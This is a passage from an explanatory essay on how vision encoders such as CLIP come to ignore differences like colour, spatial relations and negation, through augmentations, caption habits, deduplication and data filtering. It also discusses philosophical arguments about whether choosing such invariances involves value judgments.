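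Let S be the variance of the weakest important feature and N the variance of the strongest irrelevant one. Let α² be the variance that the augmentation adds to an irrelevant feature, divided by the variance the feature already has. In the simplest case, where the augmentation changes nothing else and data is unlimited, reconstruction removes the irrelevant features only if

N / (1 + α²) < S

Matching removes irrelevant features whenever α is above zero. Suppose a developer considers colour irrelevant and shape important, and colour varies nine times as much as shape. Reconstruction keeps colour until α² exceeds 8, but matching drops it as soon as the augmentation recolours the pictures at all. In the earlier worked example, recolouring half the pairs only weakened colour. Here matching drops it completely because the encoder has no room for an extra feature.

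The mathematics does not determine which features are important. A grower who needs colour would do better with reconstruction in this example. An inspector looking for hairline cracks might do better with matching, because cracks account for so little of the variance that reconstruction could fill the representation with lighting and background instead. Matching would keep the cracks if the augmentations did not alter them.

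Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant features are weak and developers know little about which augmentations would help. They recommend matching when the irrelevant features are strong, which they think is common in real data. They also show that, with either objective, more data cannot make up for badly chosen augmentations. By contrast, a model trained on labels eventually learns what to ignore if it has enough examples with the same label.

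They also tested deep networks on 100 ImageNet categories, using pixelated, noisy or blurred pictures. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, a linear probe lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average with MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches. It lost 10.5% with DINO and 12.4% with BYOL, which match altered copies of the same picture. A linear probe may put MAE at a disadvantage, since networks trained by reconstruction usually need fine-tuning to do well.

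*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that contrastive training suppresses differences within a category, while reconstruction keeps fine detail but does little to separate categories. When developers add the two losses together, the updates can conflict and make training unstable.

### What captions leave out

CLIP learns to match each picture in a batch with its own caption, using the same kind of contrastive loss as SimCLR. If people would caption two pictures the same way, this loss doesn't reward the model for telling them apart. Most people would write "a cat and a dog" whether the cat is on the left or the right, so recording the side doesn't help the model match the picture to its caption. Even the caption "a cat left of a dog" teaches the model little about sides unless the batch contains another picture of a cat and a dog, because otherwise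 the model can find the match from the animals alone.

Kamath and colleagues trace such omissions to ordinary habits of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as maxims. People say as much as the listener needs and no more. They write "a group of cats" because few readers care that there are six, and they don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog. The researchers predicted that captions would rarely mention space, number, absence or time. They searched several training collections for words such as "left of", then read 100 matches for each topic in each collection to estimate how many actually described the picture.

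| Training text | Space | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5's training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo's training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, about 32 times as often as all the spatial relations in the search combined. In a batch of 34,000 LAION pairs, only about 34 captions would describe a spatial relation, and few of those would involve the same objects.

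The researchers then tested models on multiple-choice questions about each topic. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, and Molmo, like LLaVA, is a vision-language model.

| Model | Space | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (larger) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
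| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

People got almost everything right. OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on the negation questions, which each offered four captions like "a photo of a dress that is not red". Three of the captions were wrong because the dress did have the quality named. OpenCLIP tends to ignore the word "not", so it usually picks one of those three.

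OpenCLIP did best on counting, which LAION captions mention most often, but the pictures in the counting test came from LAION, so the model may have seen them in training. Frequency also doesn't explain why Molmo beat LLaVA on space, since Molmo's training texts mention space less often. Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects, which the word search did not count, and some of the training text that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA confuses left with right.

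### Does scale help?

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale solves the problem by comparing 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, length of training and amount of data, from 80 million to 2 billion pairs. Larger models with more data did no better on space or time and only slightly better on negation. They improved at counting, but at that rate, reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The researchers acknowledge that such trends could change at much larger scales.

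The evidence is weaker for vision-language models. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 reached 61.7% accuracy on space, compared with 37.6% for the 7-billion version, but their other scores hardly differed. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on space. Their developers had not published the training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale or better data. Negation remained difficult for these models, with a best score of 64.7%.

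An OpenCLIP model trained partly on captions translated from other languages did worse than the English-only version on space, counting and time. On negation it did better, scoring 15.5% against 11.5%, but was still below chance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of every language leave these things out of captions, though the comparison involves only one model and depends on the quality of the translations.

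### Asking for the missing details

Asking people for the missing details worked much better. The researchers gave annotators the same 100 COCO pictures with different instructions. When the instructions asked for spatial relations, counts, absent things and time, all four appeared more often than with COCO's original wording. The share of captions describing a spatial relation rose from 8% to 14%, counts from 23% to 39%, absent things from 2% to 52%, and time from 2% to 44%. COCO had told its annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture. Instructions that asked only for positions and counts had almost no effect on mentions of time, and requiring longer captions did not bring in the topics that people usually omit.

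To test whether such data would improve a model, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary LLaVA data, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it only to 50.7%, or about 19 fewer correct answers on the 507 test questions. The model can learn more about counting from better examples, but after this training it still counted far less accurately than people.

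### Negation in seven languages

Mistakes about negation can be dangerous. In a radiology report, "no pleural effusion" means there is no fluid around the lungs, and a model that skips the "no" reverses the finding. Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models handle negation equally well in different languages. They translated an English test with 5,914 sets of captions into six other languages. For each picture, a model had to choose the right caption out of four, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

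They tested CLIP, which was trained mainly on English, and two models trained on several languages, SigLIP and MultiCLIP. They also applied SpaceVLM, a correction that separates what a caption affirms from what it denies. The last column shows MultiCLIP with this correction.

| Language | CLIP | SigLIP | MultiCLIP | MultiCLIP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 34.6% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
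| Spanish | 33.6% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 67.5% |
| Greek | 18.0% | 28.1% | 38.9% | 66.4% |
| Tagalog | 11.8% | 27.2% | 41.6% | 50.6% |
| Chinese | 25.5% | 31.9% | 42.5% | 38.6% |
| Russian | 20.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Arabic | 15.7% | 28.3% | 40.6% | 34.5% |

Multilingual training made the scores more even, but MultiCLIP still chose the wrong caption more often than the right one in every language. The correction raised its average score but made it much less fair, widening the gap between its best and worst languages from 4.4 points to 33.0 and lowering its scores in Chinese, Russian and Arabic.

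Moraitaki and colleagues link this to grammar. The correction helped most in languages that, like English, usually express negation with a separate word, and did little for languages with more complex systems. They also used a setting tuned on English, and tuning it for each language might narrow the gap. A developer who checked the correction only in English would see a gain of 25.5 points and miss the harm in other languages.

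The comparison has no matching test of captions without negation, so its scores can't separate trouble with negation from trouble with the language. CLIP may do badly in Arabic because it understands little Arabic of any kind. Mistranslations could also lower some scores, since Google Translate produced the captions and native speakers checked only 30 per language.

### CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* calls two pictures a "CLIP-blind pair" if they are close together in CLIP's embeddings but far apart in those of DINOv2, which was trained without captions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to find patterns in their questions about these pairs, which produced nine categories: orientation, the presence of specific features, state, quantity, position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint.

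They then built a test for models like CLIP, called MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs of pictures in each category. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both pictures with their captions, so choosing each caption at random would give 25%. In January 2024, OpenAI's CLIP got 26 of the 135 pairs right, or 19.3%. The best of the ten models tested, DFN, got 53, or 39.3%. Larger models and more data helped with only two categories, colour and state.

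Averaging the ten models' published scores gives 57% for colour and 53% for state, but only 19% for position and 13% for orientation. This fits the idea that CLIP learns what captions mention, since colour words are common in captions and spatial words are rare. However, each category has only 15 pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single-category scores, because one pair changes them by 6.67 points. Averaging over models helps only partly, because all ten were tested on the same pairs.

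Later work has raised the score of OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, reached 32.6%, or 44 pairs. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports better results than *un2CLIP*. *Revisiting Visual Representation Enhancement of VLMs via Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (October 2026) used DINOv2 to guide the fine-tuning and reported 25.9%, up from 17.8%. These are fine-tuned versions of an encoder from 2021, so their scores are weak evidence about the best encoders of 2026.

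The test's design also limits what we can conclude from it. The researchers chose pairs that OpenAI's CLIP represents almost identically, so CLIP's low score does not show how often it fails on ordinary pictures. Other models may score higher partly because the researchers did not choose the pairs to defeat them. The search finds only differences that DINOv2 keeps, so it would miss anything that both CLIP and DINOv2 ignore. When a vision-language model fails on a pair, its encoder may still have detected the difference. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi et al., 2026) describes a case from the original benchmark in which the encoder detected the right cue but the language model did not use it.

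### Which pictures count as duplicates?

Web collections contain many identical and nearly identical pictures. Removing duplicates reduces the compute needed for training, but someone has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as duplicates. A method called SemDeDup measures similarity using an existing model such as CLIP. It clusters the pictures by the model's representations of them. Within each cluster, it treats pictures as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, and from each set of duplicates it keeps the one farthest from the cluster's centre.

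In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how deduplication affects different groups of people. They trained one CLIP-style model on the 375 million image-text pairs still available from LAION-400M, and another after SemDeDup had removed half of them. For a third model, they used their own method, FairDeDup, which changes the rule for choosing which picture to keep. It uses 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, it finds the description that the pictures kept so far match least well, then keeps the picture from the next set of duplicates that best matches that description.

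Average performance barely changed. The right category was among the model's top five predictions for 89.9% of ImageNet pictures with the full data and 89.7% with either smaller collection. The researchers then tested the models on FACET, a collection of photographs of people in 52 categories, mostly occupations. For each category, they compared the share of people in each group whom the model identified correctly. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

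| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup widened the average gaps for gender and skin tone and slightly narrowed those for age. FairDeDup had smaller gaps than SemDeDup except between middle-aged and younger people. These differences are small, given that the comparison used only one model of each kind. The worst gender gap in any category varied more. It was 30.3 points with the full data, 34.6 with SemDeDup and 29.8 with FairDeDup.

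Image searches also gave mixed results. The researchers measured how far the most over-represented group exceeded its fair share of the top 1,000 results. Compared with the full data, SemDeDup increased this skew by 24% for gender and reduced it by 7% for race. FairDeDup kept the gender skew within 2% of the original and reduced the race skew by 14%, but increased the age skew by 23%.

Slyman and colleagues applied both methods to the FACET photographs, which have labels for the people in them, to see the effect on the data itself. SemDeDup reduced the share of people outside the majority gender category from 32.9% to 31.9%, and FairDeDup reduced it to 32.3%. The two methods differ only in which picture they keep from a set of duplicates, so FairDeDup could change the mix of people only because some sets contained people with different labels. Pictures that are duplicates for recognising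 a nurse, for example, can differ in ways that matter for representing nurses fairly.

In earlier tests, a model performed about equally well when SemDeDup kept a random picture from each set. Developers can therefore use other criteria to choose which picture to keep, with almost no loss of average accuracy. FairDeDup's choices depend on how CLIP associates faces with words such as "woman" or "elderly", so any bias in those associations can affect which pictures it keeps.

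### Which pictures count as good data?

Developers also remove pairs whose captions don't seem to match their pictures, because much of the text attached to web pictures is useless for training. Some of it is just the word "blank", and some was written to attract search engines. A common filter compares the CLIP representations of the picture and the caption and drops the pair if their similarity is too low.

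Hong, Kohno and colleagues audited this filter in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), using a sample of 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for choosing training data. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, as DataComp's developers had done, and compared how often different kinds of material passed.

English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other common language. They made up 35.5% of the sample before filtering and, if the overall pass rate was 30%, about 57% afterwards. CLIP was trained mainly on English, so it can give an accurate caption in another language a low score. Websites with non-Western country domains also tended to have lower pass rates, while stock-photo sites had some of the highest.

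Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues also ran 100,000 of the pictures through Amazon's face-analysis software, which found about 11,000 with exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. They call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes more of a group that the data already under-represents.

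The pattern did not hold for every group. Among people under 20, the faces labelled female were more common and passed more often. The researchers also used CLIP's representations to group faces by race. The group CLIP associated with Black people had the highest pass rate, although white faces made up about two thirds of the pictures. The group associated with Asian people had the lowest pass rate.

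These labels come from software that makes mistakes about gender and race. The audit also doesn't show that the CLIP filter removed pictures because of who was in them. Some groups' pictures may come more often from websites with careless captions, in which case even an unbiased filter would remove more of them. Whatever the cause, the filtered data contains fewer examples from those groups. A model trained on it has less chance to learn differences that matter within them, though this does not make the model invariant to anything.

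DataComp judged filters by how well models trained on the filtered data performed on a set of tests, mostly of recognising objects and finding pictures. Hong and colleagues object that this treats quality as a property of the data when it depends on the choice of tests. A filter that uses CLIP can also pass on CLIP's weaknesses. Li, Koh and Du found that CLIP is very bad at telling "left" from "right" in captions, so such a filter would be poor at separating captions that name the correct side from those that name the wrong one. Web captions mention sides so rarely that a new model needs every correct example.

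## Is choosing an invariance a value judgment?

A developer who recolours training pictures, strips accents or filters out poor captions treats some differences between inputs as unimportant. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether technical choices like these need value judgments, meaning judgments about what is good, fair or important as well as about what is true. The case that choosing an invariance needs one has four steps:

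1. Whether two inputs are similar depends on which of their features count.
2. Data alone do not settle which features count.
3. Whichever features a developer picks, the model will make some errors, and these fall on particular people.
4. To justify the choice, the developer therefore has to judge whose errors matter, and how much.

The conclusion holds for some invariances and fails for others, mainly because errors do not always harm anyone.

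### Similarity depends on which features count

*Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972) describes a spectator, a pilot and a passenger looking at the same baggage at an airport. The spectator may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about owner and destination, so each would group the bags differently. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds clear hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The two clear liquids look most alike, but to somebody thirsty, the two glasses of water are the similar pair.

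Measuring similarity by counting shared properties does not avoid this if every combination of properties is itself a property. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two different things then share the same number of properties. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, since by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

For example, if we describe a red tomato, a green tomato and a long green pepper only by whether they are red and whether they are round, we can form eight properties, each true of a different subset of the three.

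| Property | Red tomato | Green tomato | Green pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | No | No |
| Round | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not red | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not round | No | No | Yes |
| Round but not red | No | Yes | No |
| Both red and round, or neither | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red or not red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red and not red | No | No | No |

The red tomato and the green tomato share two properties, "round" and "red or not red". Each tomato also shares two properties with the pepper. Goodman's general formula is that any two things in a world of n things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, which is 2 when n is 3.

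Most people would reply that "both red and round, or neither" should not count as a property. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, defends such a reply. He considers it absurd that all things are equally similar, and avoids that conclusion by weighting properties by how natural or important they are. This allows some things to be more alike than others, but it makes similarity depend on the weights. Naturalness can rule out contrived properties, but it can't decide between colour and shape. Both are natural, and the checkout and the sorting line would weight them differently. Importance, as Goodman notes, changes with context and interest.

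Developers supply such weights when they choose positive pairs. Other developers may then use the resulting encoder's similarity scores, for example to filter data for the next model. Goodman described a comparable effect in psychology, where laboratory measurements of how alike two colours or sounds seem set a standard of similarity that then influences people's ordinary judgments.

### What data leave open

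Goodman also argues that past observations do not determine what to expect next. Suppose we measure the pressure and volume of a gas several times and the points fall on a straight line. A new point would continue some pattern whether or not it fell on that line, because we can always draw a curve through it and all the old ones.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the ugly duckling with Goodman's better-known puzzle about emeralds. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit two conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

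The no-free-lunch theorems establish the same point for machine learning. They show, as Sterkenburg explains in *Values in Machine Learning*, that for every learning algorithm there is some possible source of data on which it will probably do badly. An algorithm can therefore learn only with assumptions, called its inductive bias, that suit some situations and not others. Image augmentations are one way to supply these assumptions.

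Data can answer many more questions once somebody has chosen a task. If a grower has graded 10,000 tomatoes, an experiment will show that a model predicts the grades less accurately when it ignores colour. But the unlabelled photographs in a pretraining collection do not determine whether a model should treat a recoloured tomato as equivalent to the original. The developer of a foundation model therefore has to assume more than the developer of a tomato grader.

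### Treating similar people similarly

Moral judgments enter more directly when the inputs describe people. In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that an algorithm is fair if it treats similar people similarly. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives their condition, which must hold for any two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the algorithm assigns to the possible outcomes for person x. D measures how much these probabilities differ from those for person y, and d measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the task.

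In Fleisher's example, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth does not count, d might be 0.01. An algorithm that gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7 then breaks the condition, because D is 0.2, which is greater than d. If wealth counted and raised d to 0.3, the same chances of admission would satisfy the condition. Whoever sets d must first decide whether it is fair to consider wealth.

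Fleisher then compares two universities. At one, an algorithm has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, which helps it predict success because racism at the university holds Black students back. At the other, the algorithm has learned to allow for bias in the admissions test and unequal access to preparation, so it treats a Black applicant who scored 1250 as similar to a white applicant who scored 1400. Both algorithms can satisfy the condition if d takes race into account in the right way. Fleisher argues that only a moral judgment can distinguish the two cases, and that the condition does not supply that judgment.

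Dwork and colleagues recognised part of this problem and suggested using the best measure that society could agree on. Other researchers have tried to learn the measure, d, by asking people which cases are alike. Fleisher objects that combining many people's answers removes random mistakes but not a prejudice that most of those people share.

He also points out that an algorithm that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, since it treats everyone the same. The condition therefore cannot detect excessive invariance. If an encoder gives two patients identical representations and the algorithm uses no other information, D is zero and the condition holds, even if the patients need different treatment.

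Fleisher's examples show that a similarity measure can presuppose moral judgments, but not that every measure does. For example, a measure of similarity between two handwritten sevens need not presuppose any.

### The risk of being wrong

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make moral judgments even when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a medicine contains no dangerous dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

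The philosopher Heather Douglas developed this argument in 2000. She defines "inductive risk" as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis (quoted in Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson applies the argument to machine learning. In an example that Sterkenburg retells, a program that recognises human shapes can acceptably make more mistakes if it switches on office lights than if it stops a self-driving car from hitting people.

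A developer who makes a model ignore a difference takes a similar risk, because the difference may turn out to matter. Suppose one image model serves both the checkout and the sorting line, with these invented error rates:

| Training | Checkout errors per 1,000 | Grading errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With colour jitter | 20 | 200 |
| Without colour jitter | 60 | 50 |

Jitter prevents 40 checkout errors and causes 150 grading errors. When both businesses handle the same number of tomatoes, jitter is better only if a checkout error is more than 3.75 times (150/40) as bad as a grading error. An experiment can measure the error rates, but not how bad each error is.

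With tomatoes, the businesses could settle this by comparing how much money each error costs. Comparing a missed cancer with an unnecessary operation is harder, especially if they happen to different people. Fleisher adds that some moral values may have no common scale. If two options were exactly equal on one scale, a small improvement to either would settle the choice. If the choice stays hard after the improvement, there may be no ratio like 3.75 to find.

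One reply to Rudner is that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Philosophers usually attribute this reply to Richard Jeffrey, although Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey saw great difficulties with it. Manski similarly proposes choosing public policies without first settling on one of the theories that fit the evidence, but he still thinks such decisions involve values.

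The equivalent for an image model is to keep colour in the representation and let each user decide whether to use it. If this has few drawbacks, the developer doesn't have to choose between the checkout and the sorting line, which seriously limits the argument. But an encoder can't always keep every difference equally well. When it can't, the developer influences which differences remain easy to use. The model's final answers must still ignore some differences.

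In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument deserved criticism but defends his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that, for practical reasons, these scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they communicate their results. The developer of a foundation model is in a similar position, because other people make decisions using what the model provides.

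### Can one setting avoid both kinds of error?

Ideally, a model would ignore every harmless change and notice every important one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed that training a model to ignore all changes below a certain size is not enough to achieve this (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020).

Suppose we measure a change to a picture by adding up the changes to its pixels. Redrawing one stroke might turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 and measure 20, while sliding the 3 sideways might measure 60. A model that ignores only changes smaller than 20 may misread the 3 after it moves, but one that ignores everything up to 60 will read the 5 as a 3. No limit guarantees that the model reads both correctly, because the harmless change is larger than the important one.

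A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed pictures with the same right answer closer together than pictures with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original task perfectly, because anyone who had it could identify a new digit by finding the closest labelled example. Fleisher's criticism of fairness measures is similar, because we also need to know much of the answer before we can build a fairness measure.

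To test existing classifiers, the researchers altered handwritten digits, either by changing a few pixels or by changing the brightness of any pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then asked 40 people to read a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When a researcher made the 0.4 changes by hand, at least 70% of readers agreed on a new digit in 88% of cases, compared with 37% for an automatic method.

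The table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people about digits that now looked like a different number. ABS and Binary-ABS are designed to resist small changes.

| Classifier | Unaltered digits | A few pixels changed | Changes up to 0.3 | Changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 99% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

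The classifiers with defences were much more likely to miss a real change. In a series of models trained to resist larger and larger changes, those that resisted the largest changes missed real ones most often.

Another classifier came with a proof that it would give the original answer for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 digits that the researchers had altered by hand. The proof was correct, but its usefulness depended on the assumption that such changes leave the digit the same.

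These experiments used small pictures of digits, the only vision task on which models of the time could resist large changes. They also tested the models' final answers rather than their internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues cite other work in which robust models were less likely than ordinary ones to give different-looking pictures similar representations, so the trade-off may not apply to encoders.

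The trade-off can also be less severe. When the researchers added small rotations and shifts to the training, which leave a digit the same, robust models agreed with people more often. Those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended model. Developers could also avoid part of the trade-off with cropping. The trade-off is therefore good evidence that a crude measure of similarity will cause errors of one kind or the other, but developers have to measure how many errors each setting causes.

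### Is the argument too quick?

The value-free ideal is that only epistemic considerations, those that concern truth or accuracy, should influence scientific reasoning. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls this ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning. Sterkenburg agrees that machine learning also needs non-epistemic considerations, but thinks some arguments reach this conclusion too quickly.

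His main target is Johnson's argument that machine learning cannot be free of social values. Data never fully determine a conclusion, so every learning program relies on further principles, such as a preference for simplicity. According to Johnson, we cannot separate principles that serve only truth from those that reflect social values.

Sterkenburg replies that moral values do not automatically fill a gap in the evidence. If nothing can ultimately justify predicting the future from the past, as David Hume argued, moral values cannot justify it either. Knowledge of the subject can also fill the gap. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a network to recognize handwritten digits despite small shifts and distortions. Their reason was epistemic, since a 7 moved slightly to the left is still a 7.

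Sterkenburg reaches the same conclusion as Johnson by looking at what engineers do. LeCun and colleagues could not train the network to reduce the number of wrong answers directly, because their method needs a loss that changes smoothly. They used the squared error instead, and started training from random values in a certain range. The evidence did not require exactly these choices, and they made them partly for convenience.

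This route supports only a fairly weak conclusion, because Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical considerations like these belong with ethical and social values. An engineer's choice of random starting values may have no moral importance. Sterkenburg also largely sets aside inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument for the role of values. The four-step argument depends on inductive risk, because it brings in moral values through the harm that errors cause. Sterkenburg's criticism shows that the first two steps of that argument are not enough without the third, but it does not refute the argument.

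Developers often choose an invariance only to make the model more accurate, which is an epistemic aim. For example, a developer may add colour jitter only because it makes the network learn more about shape. But a single accuracy score depends on which inputs the developer tests, and it usually gives all mistakes equal weight. Equal weighting may be reasonable for identifying everyday objects, but not for a medical test in which a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

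Sterkenburg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward between reasons that motivate a choice and reasons that justify it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes for better healthcare benefits for elderly people to make money, but inequality in healthcare may still justify the vote. Similarly, a developer may use colour jitter for purely technical reasons, but may need a moral justification for offering the model to clinics if the jitter makes some diagnoses worse.

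### Does the decision belong to the user?

Another objection is that whoever deploys a model should decide which errors are acceptable. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* gives this some support by arguing that we can judge a model only in relation to a purpose. A good model has to suit its users and the circumstances of its use as well as the thing it represents. The paper gives the example of a system that learned to classify pastries and later to identify cancer cells. Its original developers could hardly have weighed the harm of a missed cancer, but a hospital that adopts such a system can and should.

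But a hospital can only take account of errors it knows about, and can only choose among the models it can get. If it buys an encoder that discards colour and can't retrain it, the hospital can reject the encoder but can't make it keep colour, so the developer has already made part of the decision. The developer's share of the responsibility is larger for uses that are easy to foresee, and larger still if it advertises the model for them.

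### What do "hidden" and "unexamined" add?

A choice is hidden from people if they can't find out that somebody made it, or what it does. It is unexamined if nobody has compared the alternatives by their effects on the people who would bear the errors. A choice can be hidden or unexamined without being both. Chen and colleagues published SimCLR's colour settings and compared several strengths, so the choice was not hidden from engineers. But they judged the strengths by accuracy on ImageNet, which left the effect on a grower unexamined. A company could also study an invariance carefully and keep the results secret.

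Even publishing every setting may not reveal what a model ignores. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) compares features that experts choose with features that a network constructs. A psychiatrist can choose to measure the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan and explain why it is relevant. It is much harder to trace how a network arrived at its own features, or to tell whether they reflect anything a psychiatrist would consider relevant.

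Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, explain how a field can adopt values without discussing them. After a deep-learning model won the 2012 ImageNet contest, researchers increasingly compared methods in settings with plenty of data and computing power. Deep learning does best in those settings, so the comparisons favoured it further and also favoured organisations that could afford the data and computers. Dotan and Milli argue that when people see such a change simply as progress, they accept its values by default. Augmentations may spread in a similar way, since a set that works well on ImageNet can become the starting point for images of street scenes or cells.

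Calling an invariance "hidden" or "unexamined" does not show that choosing it was wrong. An unexamined invariance may harm nobody, and a company could openly accept serious harm to a few people for a small benefit to many. The words matter more for responsibility, because a harm that a simple test would have revealed is harder to excuse than one nobody could have foreseen. "Hidden" can also mislead by suggesting that developers conceal their choices, when they may only have copied someone else's settings.

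### A criterion

Ward points out that values influence every scientific project in a trivial sense, since somebody had to decide it was worth doing. A useful criterion must therefore allow most technical choices to be morally unimportant. One such criterion is that an invariance is morally important in a particular use if it leads to wrong answers that seriously harm some people and a practical alternative would spare them without doing comparable harm to others.

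Experiments can show who gets wrong answers and whether an alternative would help. Deciding which harms are serious or comparable takes moral judgment, so the criterion does not make the question purely technical. But if an invariance causes no harmful errors, there are no harms to weigh. The criterion applies to each use of an invariance separately, so ignoring colour could be harmless at a checkout but harmful in a clinic. The people harmed do not have to belong to a recognised group.

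LeCun and colleagues trained a digit reader on postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. Ignoring small shifts is harmless here because a shifted 7 is still a 7, whoever wrote it. But the researchers reported that the network made errors on handwriting styles missing from its training data, and people who write in those styles might have reason to complain about the choice of data.

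Johnson gives a morally important example, which Sterkenburg retells, of a sleeping drug whose clinical trials did not account for differences between men's and women's metabolism. The regulator approved the drug, and women took doses that were too high. The recommended dose was in effect invariant to the patient's sex, although the right dose depended on it. The error put women at risk, and the researchers could have avoided it by analysing the results for women separately. They need not have intended harm, since one dose for everybody may have seemed a reasonable simplification.

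A foundation model that discounts skin tone could meet the same criterion if a clinic used it to diagnose inflammation. To establish that, researchers would have to show that this invariance causes the model to misdiagnose some patients, and that a different augmentation would prevent those errors without causing equally serious ones for other patients.

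## Are missed differences erased or only unused?

If a vision-language model misses a difference, whether later training can restore it depends largely on whether the encoder erased it. Researchers have traced several kinds of missed detail through these models and found much of it still in the representations.

### What later stages cannot restore

A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets the limit. Let A be an attribute of the input, such as a tomato's ripeness, let Z be the representation, and let g be everything the model does afterwards. Then

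I(A; g(Z)) ≤ I(A; Z)

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much we can learn about one quantity from another. Suppose half the tomatoes are ripe, so ripeness carries one bit of information. If the encoder gives ripe and unripe tomatoes the same numbers, I(A; Z) is 0, and no later stage, however large, can grade them better than by guessing. If the encoder records ripeness but gets a random 10% of tomatoes wrong, I(A; Z) is 0.53 bits, and no later stage can grade more than 90% correctly.

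This makes a loss permanent only if all of the following hold:

- The encoder stays frozen. Retraining it on the original pictures produces a new Z.
- The difference is truly gone. Approximate invariance usually leaves a trace that later stages can amplify.
- The model has no other route to the input, such as a second encoder, a written description, or the patch vectors that LLaVA receives and CLIP's summary vector leaves out.

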